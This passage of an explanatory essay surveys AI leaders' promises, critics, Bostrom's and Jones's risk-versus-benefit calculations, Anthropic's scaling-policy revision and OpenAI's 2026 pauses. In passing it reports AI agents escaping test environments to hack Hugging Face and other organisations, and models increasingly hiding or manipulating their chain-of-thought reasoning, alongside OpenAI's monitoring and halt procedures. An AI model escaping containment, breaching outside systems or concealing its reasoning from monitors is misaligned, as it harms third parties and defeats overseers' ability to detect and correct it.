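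*Sam Altman*, a post on the news site Slashdot (BeauHD, 2026), quotes Altman describing people who think AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco" should keep it and dole out the benefits. Altman said he understood this view but called it a completely unacceptable trade-off. He prefers wide access and light regulation, which he admits will bring some hacks and scams "as society figures out the resilience" (Thubron, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening*). He thinks this is worth it because people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI, meaning at least a hundred times more.

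He also said that he does not accept "the really catastrophic risks", such as a serious loss of control to AI. Three weeks earlier he had told Fortune that OpenAI would "not put the world in harm's way" for the sake of the benefits. The two statements are compatible if "harm's way" means catastrophe. OpenAI has also supported some regulation, including a proposal in Congress to place outside safety evaluators at the top AI companies.

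There is a good case for Altman's view. A single company that controlled the most powerful technology in the world would be dangerous even with good intentions, and people often accept risks in exchange for benefits. Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. But carmakers must meet safety standards before selling a car, drivers need licenses, and insurance pays at least some of the victims. Amodei also uses the examples of cars, airplanes and drugs, and concludes that outside testers should examine the most capable AI models and that the government should be able to block a dangerous release.

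Comparing the number of good and bad uses also leaves out how large each harm is and who suffers it. If a million people each save an hour and hackers shut down one hospital, the good uses outnumber the bad by a million to one, but that ratio doesn't reflect how badly the patients are hurt. By making an exception for catastrophes, Altman acknowledges that size matters. But the "major hacks" he would accept could themselves be very large, so someone has to decide which harms count as catastrophes.

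Critics of the interview mostly asked who should make that decision. Florida governor Ron DeSantis objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" making it for everyone else. His state had just asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party had approved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, thought Altman was telling the public to "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Marcus's reading misses Altman's point about wide access, although OpenAI does gain from light regulation.

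Some of the harms have already occurred. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's systems escaped from its test environment during an evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find an answer. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Altman called the incident OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. Other OpenAI agents got into Australian government data. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also had agents break out of test environments and hack outside companies. In September, Axios (2026) quoted Altman saying that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

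In June 2025, Altman wrote that the best path might be to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. By October 2026 he was saying that no lab had solved alignment, while OpenAI and its rivals kept selling increasingly capable models to the public. He could reply that these models are not yet superintelligence, and that companies learn how to make AI safe partly by seeing how people use it.

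### What has arrived so far

Some of what the leaders forecast has come true. Altman had predicted that AI would produce novel insights in 2026, and that September an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, sooner than he had expected. In November mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. Both were among the hardest problems in mathematics, and a forecast in 2024 that either would be solved by 2026 would have sounded reckless.

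Weather forecasts have improved, which helps even people who have never used a chatbot. AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that a Google DeepMind model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. The extra day gives towns more time to evacuate.

AI has also become much cheaper, as Altman predicted. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

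Thubron's complaint that AI's benefits are mostly small and experimental therefore looks too harsh, but he is right that the cures haven't come. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced a late-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*). The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if the trial goes well.

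The wider economy doesn't yet show the boom that Amodei thinks possible. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports that American businesses produced 2.1 per cent more per hour in the third quarter than a year earlier, near the bottom of the range for the past two years. At that rate output per hour doubles in 33 years, whereas an economy growing by 10 to 20 per cent a year would double its output in four to seven. Total output did grow at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent that quarter, but *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributes this partly to consumer spending and partly to business investment driven by the AI build-out. Spending on data centers counts as growth before anyone benefits from what they produce.

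*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that American workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause and may not yet be a cause at all. Still, one would expect a falling share early on if Amodei's hyper-inequality were coming.

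Defenders of the promise can reasonably ask for more time. American factories began buying electric motors in the 1890s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. The figures for 2026 are weak evidence about the 2030s, but they do show that some people have borne burdens before most of the benefits have arrived.

### The critics, and the cost of delay

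The science writer Adam Becker thinks the whole vision is a kind of faith. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, the political scientist Farrell (2025) explains what Becker calls the "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that if people "align the AI, avert the apocalypse", technology will take care of everything else. Becker traces these hopes to science fiction and to writers who predicted a superintelligent future long before chatbots existed. Farrell compares the believers to the alchemists who promised Renaissance kings gold and eternal life. He concedes that the vision may have been useful, since without it investors might never have paid for the early breakthroughs.

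The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything can be used to justify any sacrifice in the meantime. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centers by arguing that people wouldn't cooperate well enough to solve climate change anyway, so the best hope was to build the AI that could.

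The institute also recalls an earlier race in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and the program missed its goals.

In 2025, both critics doubted that AI would get this far this soon. Farrell did not expect current methods to lead to self-improving AGI soon, and the institute cited a survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Those doubts look much weaker now. The argument about costs has held up better because it doesn't depend on AI failing. Even if AI did eventually help with the climate, Schmidt's reasoning would be just as convenient for the companies, and the emissions would still have come first.

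The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity. However much robots produce, land by the sea is limited, only one person can win an election, and a friend who spends the evening with one person can't spend it with another. This is a good answer to Musk, because people would still need some way to decide who gets a house by the sea. The argument matters much less for Amodei's promise, since curing one person of cancer doesn't prevent doctors from curing the next.

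Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026) reports that he told AI scientists many of the right ethical principles are already known. He said the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, were missing. Altman's "good governance" and Khosla's condition about politics depend on much the same institutions.

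The strongest reply to all these critics is that people will die because of delay. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If AI could one day prevent 95 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about nine million more deaths, a greater harm than almost any that AI has yet threatened. Anyone who wants to slow AI development has to take that number seriously, and critics who treat the promised cures as marketing usually fail to do so.

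But delaying AI by a year might not delay the cures by a year. Amodei himself says experiments and trials will slow medicine even when intelligence is plentiful, and a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators. Faster trials might therefore save as many lives as faster AI. People dying of cancer also gain nothing when a data center keeps its neighbors awake or a laid-off clerk gets no help. Companies and governments could pay to remedy most of these harms now without delaying any cures.

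## Calculations that accept a risk of extinction for the promised gains

One can weigh the deaths that delaying AI would cause against the risk that AI kills everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and argues that people alive today could gain from building superintelligence even if the chance of extinction were high. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had persuaded many people to take that risk seriously, and the new paper's conclusion dismayed some of his admirers.

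Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during surgery but will soon die without it. In his view, refusing superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

### The 97 per cent limit

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

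(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, each person would swap 40 expected years for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400, which is worth 42.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good. The 97 per cent figure means only that launching raises life expectancy at any lower risk, if the assumptions hold. Bostrom has since told critics that it isn't meant to show that a risk that high is acceptable.

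### If the promise might fail

One of those assumptions is that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. The following calculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, relaxes that assumption. Suppose survivors have only a 10 per cent chance of the 1,400 years and otherwise keep their 40. They can then expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit falls to 1 − 40/176, or about 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, they can expect 53.6 years, and the limit falls to about 25 per cent.

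The drop is much steeper for people who care less about the distant future. If they discount later years at Bostrom's middle rate of 3 per cent a year, an average of 40 more years of life counts as about 18, and an average of 1,400 counts as only about 33.

| Chance that survivors get the 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking, no discounting | Highest risk worth taking, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
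| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

The answer therefore depends heavily on how far people can trust the promise. It could fail if aging proves hard to reverse, the treatments cost too much, or whoever controls the AI doesn't share them.

Without discounting, though, even someone who is 99 per cent sure the promise is false should accept a one-in-four chance of extinction, because 1 per cent of 1,400 years is still 14 years. A promise of 14,000 years, with the same 1 per cent chance of coming true, would raise the limit back to about 78 per cent. Leaders could make up for their listeners' doubts by promising more, much as a higher estimate of Bliss raised the saving that Ramsey's rule required. That seems a good reason to distrust the undiscounted calculation when the promise is both huge and unproven.

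### How long to wait

People could also launch later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, while one person in 40 dies of ordinary causes. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁))

*p* is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, people should launch at once. Waiting makes sense as long as another year of research lowers the risk enough to outweigh a year of ordinary deaths.

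Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk, which is well worth a 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year. The best time to launch under the formula is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent and another year would remove less than 2 points. With that launch date, each person can expect about 910 more years, compared with 700 from launching immediately. Waiting until the risk reached 1 per cent would take 37 years. About 60 per cent of the people alive today would die first, and the average would drop to about 570 years.

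Very slow progress also favors an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. If research cut that 50 per cent risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the model would be to launch at once.

Bostrom then adds three adjustments, each on top of the last. The table uses figures from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and again assumes that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

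| Model | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding a life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of later centuries. A better life after the launch shortens the wait. The last adjustment reflects that ten more years mean more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

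None of these changes moves the launch date very far, which Bostrom takes as a sign that his result is robust. But the similar dates depend on steady progress in safety. With a 50 per cent risk and no such progress, the unadjusted model favors launching at once, while the model with 3 per cent discounting favors never launching.

### Whose lives set the date

The average of 40 years also hides a conflict between the old and the young. Under the same formula, with a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years, until the risk is near 11 per cent, while someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months and accept a risk of 48 per cent.

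Policy analysts often give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that doing so favors an earlier launch, because the sick and the old have less time to wait and the poor and miserable have less to lose. He rejects the view that people have had a full life by about seventy, which would give more weight to the young and so favor delay. One reason is that old people themselves seem to disagree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

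The argument about the poor is weaker because it assumes the new medicine reaches them. Bostrom's paper does not address who would gain most. If rich countries kept the treatments for themselves, poor people would face the full risk for very little gain, and giving their interests extra weight would favor waiting.

### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

The models described so far treat every year of research as equally useful. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much faster once they can study the finished system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first weeks or months after AGI exists, then 25 per cent a year for about another year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for several years, and 2 per cent a year after that. If the first stage lasted four months, the risk would halve by the end of the second. At 2 per cent a year,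 halving it again would take 34 years.

He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then delay full deployment for some months or a few years while safety improves fastest. In many of his scenarios, speeding up the early work is worthwhile too. But the recommendation depends on assumed rates of safety progress. If researchers could learn just as much from earlier, weaker systems, the only reason to hurry toward the capability would be the lives lost to delay.

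Bostrom adds safety tests for a system whose danger nobody knows at the start. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four times out of five. The best policy is to launch soon after repeated passes and keep working after failures. Neither the Xhosa prophets nor Mao set such a stopping rule. Bostrom points out that the rule has value only if the people in charge act on the results.

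He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military programs or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so such a pause would probably end while safety was still improving quickly. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

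### More money or longer lives

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has weighed extinction against wealth as well as health. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), he measures the value of a year of life with the function

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

*c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. *γ* measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If *γ* equals 1, the logarithm of *c* replaces the fraction. *ū* is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which has a value of zero. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life is worth about $250,000, six times today's annual consumption of about $40,000.

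He first supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. If *γ* is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, for either value of *γ*. Jones admits that he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

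The acceptable risk drops so sharply because, when *γ* is 2, the function becomes 7 − 1/*c*. Life today is worth 6, doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and unlimited consumption raises it only to 7. Moving from 6 to 7 justifies at most a one-in-seven chance of losing the 6. Ordinary growth would close part of the gap anyway, which brings the limit down to about 7 per cent.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI. It also allows for AI that halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent. The table shows the highest risk worth taking under this model.

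| How fast extra consumption loses value (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives justify far more risk than wealth does, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. By this reasoning, Elon Musk's promise of a world in which money doesn't matter is a poor reason to risk extinction, at least for people who already live comfortably. Amodei's promise of cures is a much better reason. Jones notes that people with very low incomes could reasonably accept more risk for money alone.

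In his second model, the choice is to use the AI now or never. He adds that waiting may be better while the risk can still fall, so his limits apply only once research can't reduce it further.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive now. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) also counted future people and came close to the opposite conclusion. It estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the stars of its galactic supercluster. Even by its most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

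Although this seems to favor haste, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny share of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and reduced the utilitarian's duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

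In the earlier example, waiting 9.4 years left a risk of 19 per cent, and waiting 37 years would have cut it to 1 per cent. For existing people, that reduction did not justify the extra 28 years. By the 2003 paper's standard, it would justify a delay of more than 170 million years.

Bostrom's two papers are consistent with each other. He wrote in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age before the benefits arrive, and in 2026 he worked out that balance. He had planned to analyze the timing for future generations too, but dropped it to keep the paper shorter and says that part "might never get done". He also sets aside stranger questions, such as whether the AI systems could have moral claims.

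Most people probably give future generations some weight, but not equal weight. One reader of the paper suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes later. In the 50 per cent example, this would move the launch from 9.4 years to almost 20 and reduce the risk from 19 per cent to about 6. There, a modest concern for the future changes the answer more than any of Bostrom's adjustments did.

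Counting future people does not always favor caution. Jones found that if AI halves the death rate and the future counts almost as much as the present, an extinction risk of up to about 90 per cent is worth taking, because all later generations would live longer too. But this result assumes that AI must be launched now or never. If a later generation could launch the same AI more safely, nearly all of those people would live longer anyway.

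### Consent and the wish for the world to continue

Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his biggest influences, criticises him sharply in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom recommend haste and later say he had only explored one theory. He also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but ignores most of what they want. He thinks hardly any ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1 per cent risk of everyone dying for a chance to live to 1,000.

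Häggström mainly objects to the lack of consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies or governments would decide whether to launch superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A defender of haste could reply that people who die of cancer during a pause haven't consented to the pause either. This is a fair objection to a pause imposed without a vote, but it supports holding a vote rather than launching without one.

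Bostrom has answered several similar criticisms. He says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it may be one of several views that belong in a sensible morality. He thinks it is worth working out what each view implies, as he did for future people in 2003. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. This is true of most budgets, but a government that spends little on the year 2300 can still regard human extinction as a disaster.

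Bostrom replies that the paper does consider how people feel about their children and families. He argues that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, so the two preferences roughly cancel out. This reply covers love between people who are already alive, but not the wish that there should be grandchildren at all, or that the world should go on after one's own death.

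Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also represent the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then also pass his simplest test, because the average rises from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would call such a launch monstrous, yet it would leave survivors who could have children, whereas a 97 per cent chance of extinction would probably leave nobody.

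Bostrom answers that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that people may object to the unequal outcomes. But a calculation of life expectancy includes neither consideration. Jones acknowledges the same gap in his own model, where a 10 per cent chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the risk they should accept.

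## Why AI companies say they cannot slow down alone

Bostrom's formulas give the best date for launching superintelligence as if one careful person were choosing it. But several companies are choosing at once, and each can cite the others as a reason not to slow down. Their leaders increasingly say that a slower pace would be safer, and that a company slowing down alone would fall behind and achieve little else.

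### What Anthropic promised, and what it promises now

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 that without a coordinated global slowdown, companies in many countries would go on competing at breakneck speed (Clark, 2026, published in the newsletter *Import AI 458*). He called this "not an ideal situation" but the one people find themselves in. He said one could describe plausible ways for AI to kill everyone on the planet, and that to think the work carried no risk would be "an act of hubris or insanity". He also thought AI systems might be able to build their own successors within two years. If there were an elegant way to slow development and give people more time, he said, that "would likely be a good thing".

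Clark described the competition almost as if no one controlled it, but Anthropic is one of the competitors. Someone at OpenAI could give the same lecture and cite Anthropic as the reason nobody can stop.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had given up a promise to stop training under certain conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model passed a set level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If Anthropic couldn't provide those safeguards, it would stop training and not release the model. It was unusual for a company to set such a rule for itself. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far.

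Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem", in which people each act sensibly on their own but produce a result that is bad for all of them. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

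When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest standards. RAND, a research institute, had judged that security against the most capable hostile states was "currently not possible".

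Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member said the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance, and the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without regulation.

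The point about impossible standards is the strongest of these. A rule that nobody could satisfy would in effect have permanently removed one of the more careful companies from the field, and a promise that the company expected to break would have meant little. Anthropic said it had also considered keeping the old wording and quietly defining the higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but had rejected this.

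The claim that stopping wouldn't help anyone is weaker. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with starting a "race to the top", because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If rivals copied the promise, they may also copy its withdrawal. The company could have promised a pause of, say, three months, which would have set it back less than an open-ended halt and still shown its rivals that it was willing to go first.

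Some promises to delay remain, in an appendix about competitors. They depend on what the other companies are doing:

| | All close rivals have strong safeguards | Some close rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It will delay | It will delay |
| The race is close | It will delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs | No promise to delay |

The danger is greatest in the bottom right-hand corner, which resembles the situation that Clark described. Anthropic has to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that it leads, or "strong evidence" that all of its close rivals are careful, so when it isn't sure, it may carry on. Suppose every company adopted the same appendix. If the race were close and none of them could yet show that its models were safe, none would have to wait for any other. But if all except one had strong safeguards, the last would have to catch up before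 continuing, so the appendix might keep good behavior going once it had started.

Anthropic (2026) had updated the policy again by 26 May. That November, in an amended filing for its share sale, the company said it had met its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, based on what it expected from future models. In the February version of the policy, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic planned to respond with ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, and a public risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert, but whether it would also wait depended on its rivals.

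### From a petition to a pause

Proposals for international oversight of AI are older than these arguments. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested an international agency for superintelligence in May 2023. After three years in which both companies built stronger models, OpenAI again called for an international body in June 2026, and Anthropic called for one too.

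A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 people signed it on the first day, all employees of companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The software developer Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

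More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). Their statement left open when anyone should use those tools, which made it easy for a chief executive to sign. The request was still useful, because nobody can negotiate a slowdown in a hurry without some way to check that the others have slowed.

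Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a belief that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a company would keep going even if it knew its rivals had stopped. Clark and the signers describe a slightly different situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, in which they would gladly slow down if they could be sure that the others would. Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties, while an assurance game may need only reliable information about what everyone else is doing.

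Events soon tested whether a company could slow down alone. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked outside organizations. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI delayed the release and told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

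Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while researchers tried smaller ones and looked for evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many other workloads involving Astra had stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays".

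Some safety precautions use computing power continuously. OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity while the model works, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. The goal is to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and if staff can't show within another 30 that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to halt the work. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A competitor that skips it can use that computing power to go faster, so the race argument applies to everyday precautions as well as to pauses.

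The pause did not stop research. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. AI agents were doing much of the work, although a person had to step in during most of the four-to-eight-hour jobs they completed successfully. A company can therefore pause its most dangerous training and keep learning quickly in other ways. This means a pause puts a company at less of a disadvantage than the race argument suggests, but also slows its research less.

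OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the warning. Around the same time, Pachocki (2026) went further than any of the company's official announcements in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on its website. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry adopted shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

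His worry was partly technical. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The company tries not to train this text directly, so that the model has no reason to hide anything there. But Pachocki reported that the method is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer ones can do more without writing anything down. He thought Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but he also thought progress on alignment might not stay ahead of progress in general intelligence.

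Pachocki thought the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was that people will need capable AI to protect themselves from other people's AI. In sharper words than Clark's, he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and that racing at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has understood the stakes. Yet in the same essay, after calling for a slowdown, he made the race argument himself. He said OpenAI was steering its research toward AI that improves itself because this was the only way to stay at the frontier.

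He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Anthropic had dropped roughly the same promise in February. He didn't say what would count as needed, so a reader can't tell in advance when OpenAI will stop, or afterwards whether it should have.

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the state lawmakers who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI asked the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. American competition law makes this difficult because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Companies that agreed to delay new models might have a good defense in court, but their lawyers would want the federal government's approval first.

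The federal government did not favor a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause." Anthropic made a partial pause of its own, and OpenAI paused again in late September. On 29 September the administration and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors could eventually supply the reliable information that cooperation in an assurance game requires.

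In November OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with eight other companies and six countries. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) points out that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without them, the call would do little to reassure a company worried about being the only one to slow down.

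Events in 2026 made the claim that no company can slow down alone look too strong. OpenAI paused on its own, complained about the cost, and was still among the leaders a few weeks later. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had an unusually direct interest in it because its own system had just broken into someone else's. No company has tried pausing for a year to reduce a danger that would fall mostly on other people, which would be a much harder test.

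### Whether China is racing

The companies compete mainly with one another, but when they argue that even the whole American industry could not stop, they usually cite China as the reason. In a statement that Willison quotes, Amodei warns that authoritarian governments could build "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US". President Trump has made the point more simply, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

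Trump's line appears in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who doubt that there is such a race. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders don't talk or behave, at least in public, as if they were trying to beat America to it. The American government hasn't been consistent either, having repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a country in a desperate race would be unlikely to do.

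Rendall and colleagues also quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating. Drawing on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work with colleagues, Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain overstated a foreign threat. One was the missile gap, when the Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength.

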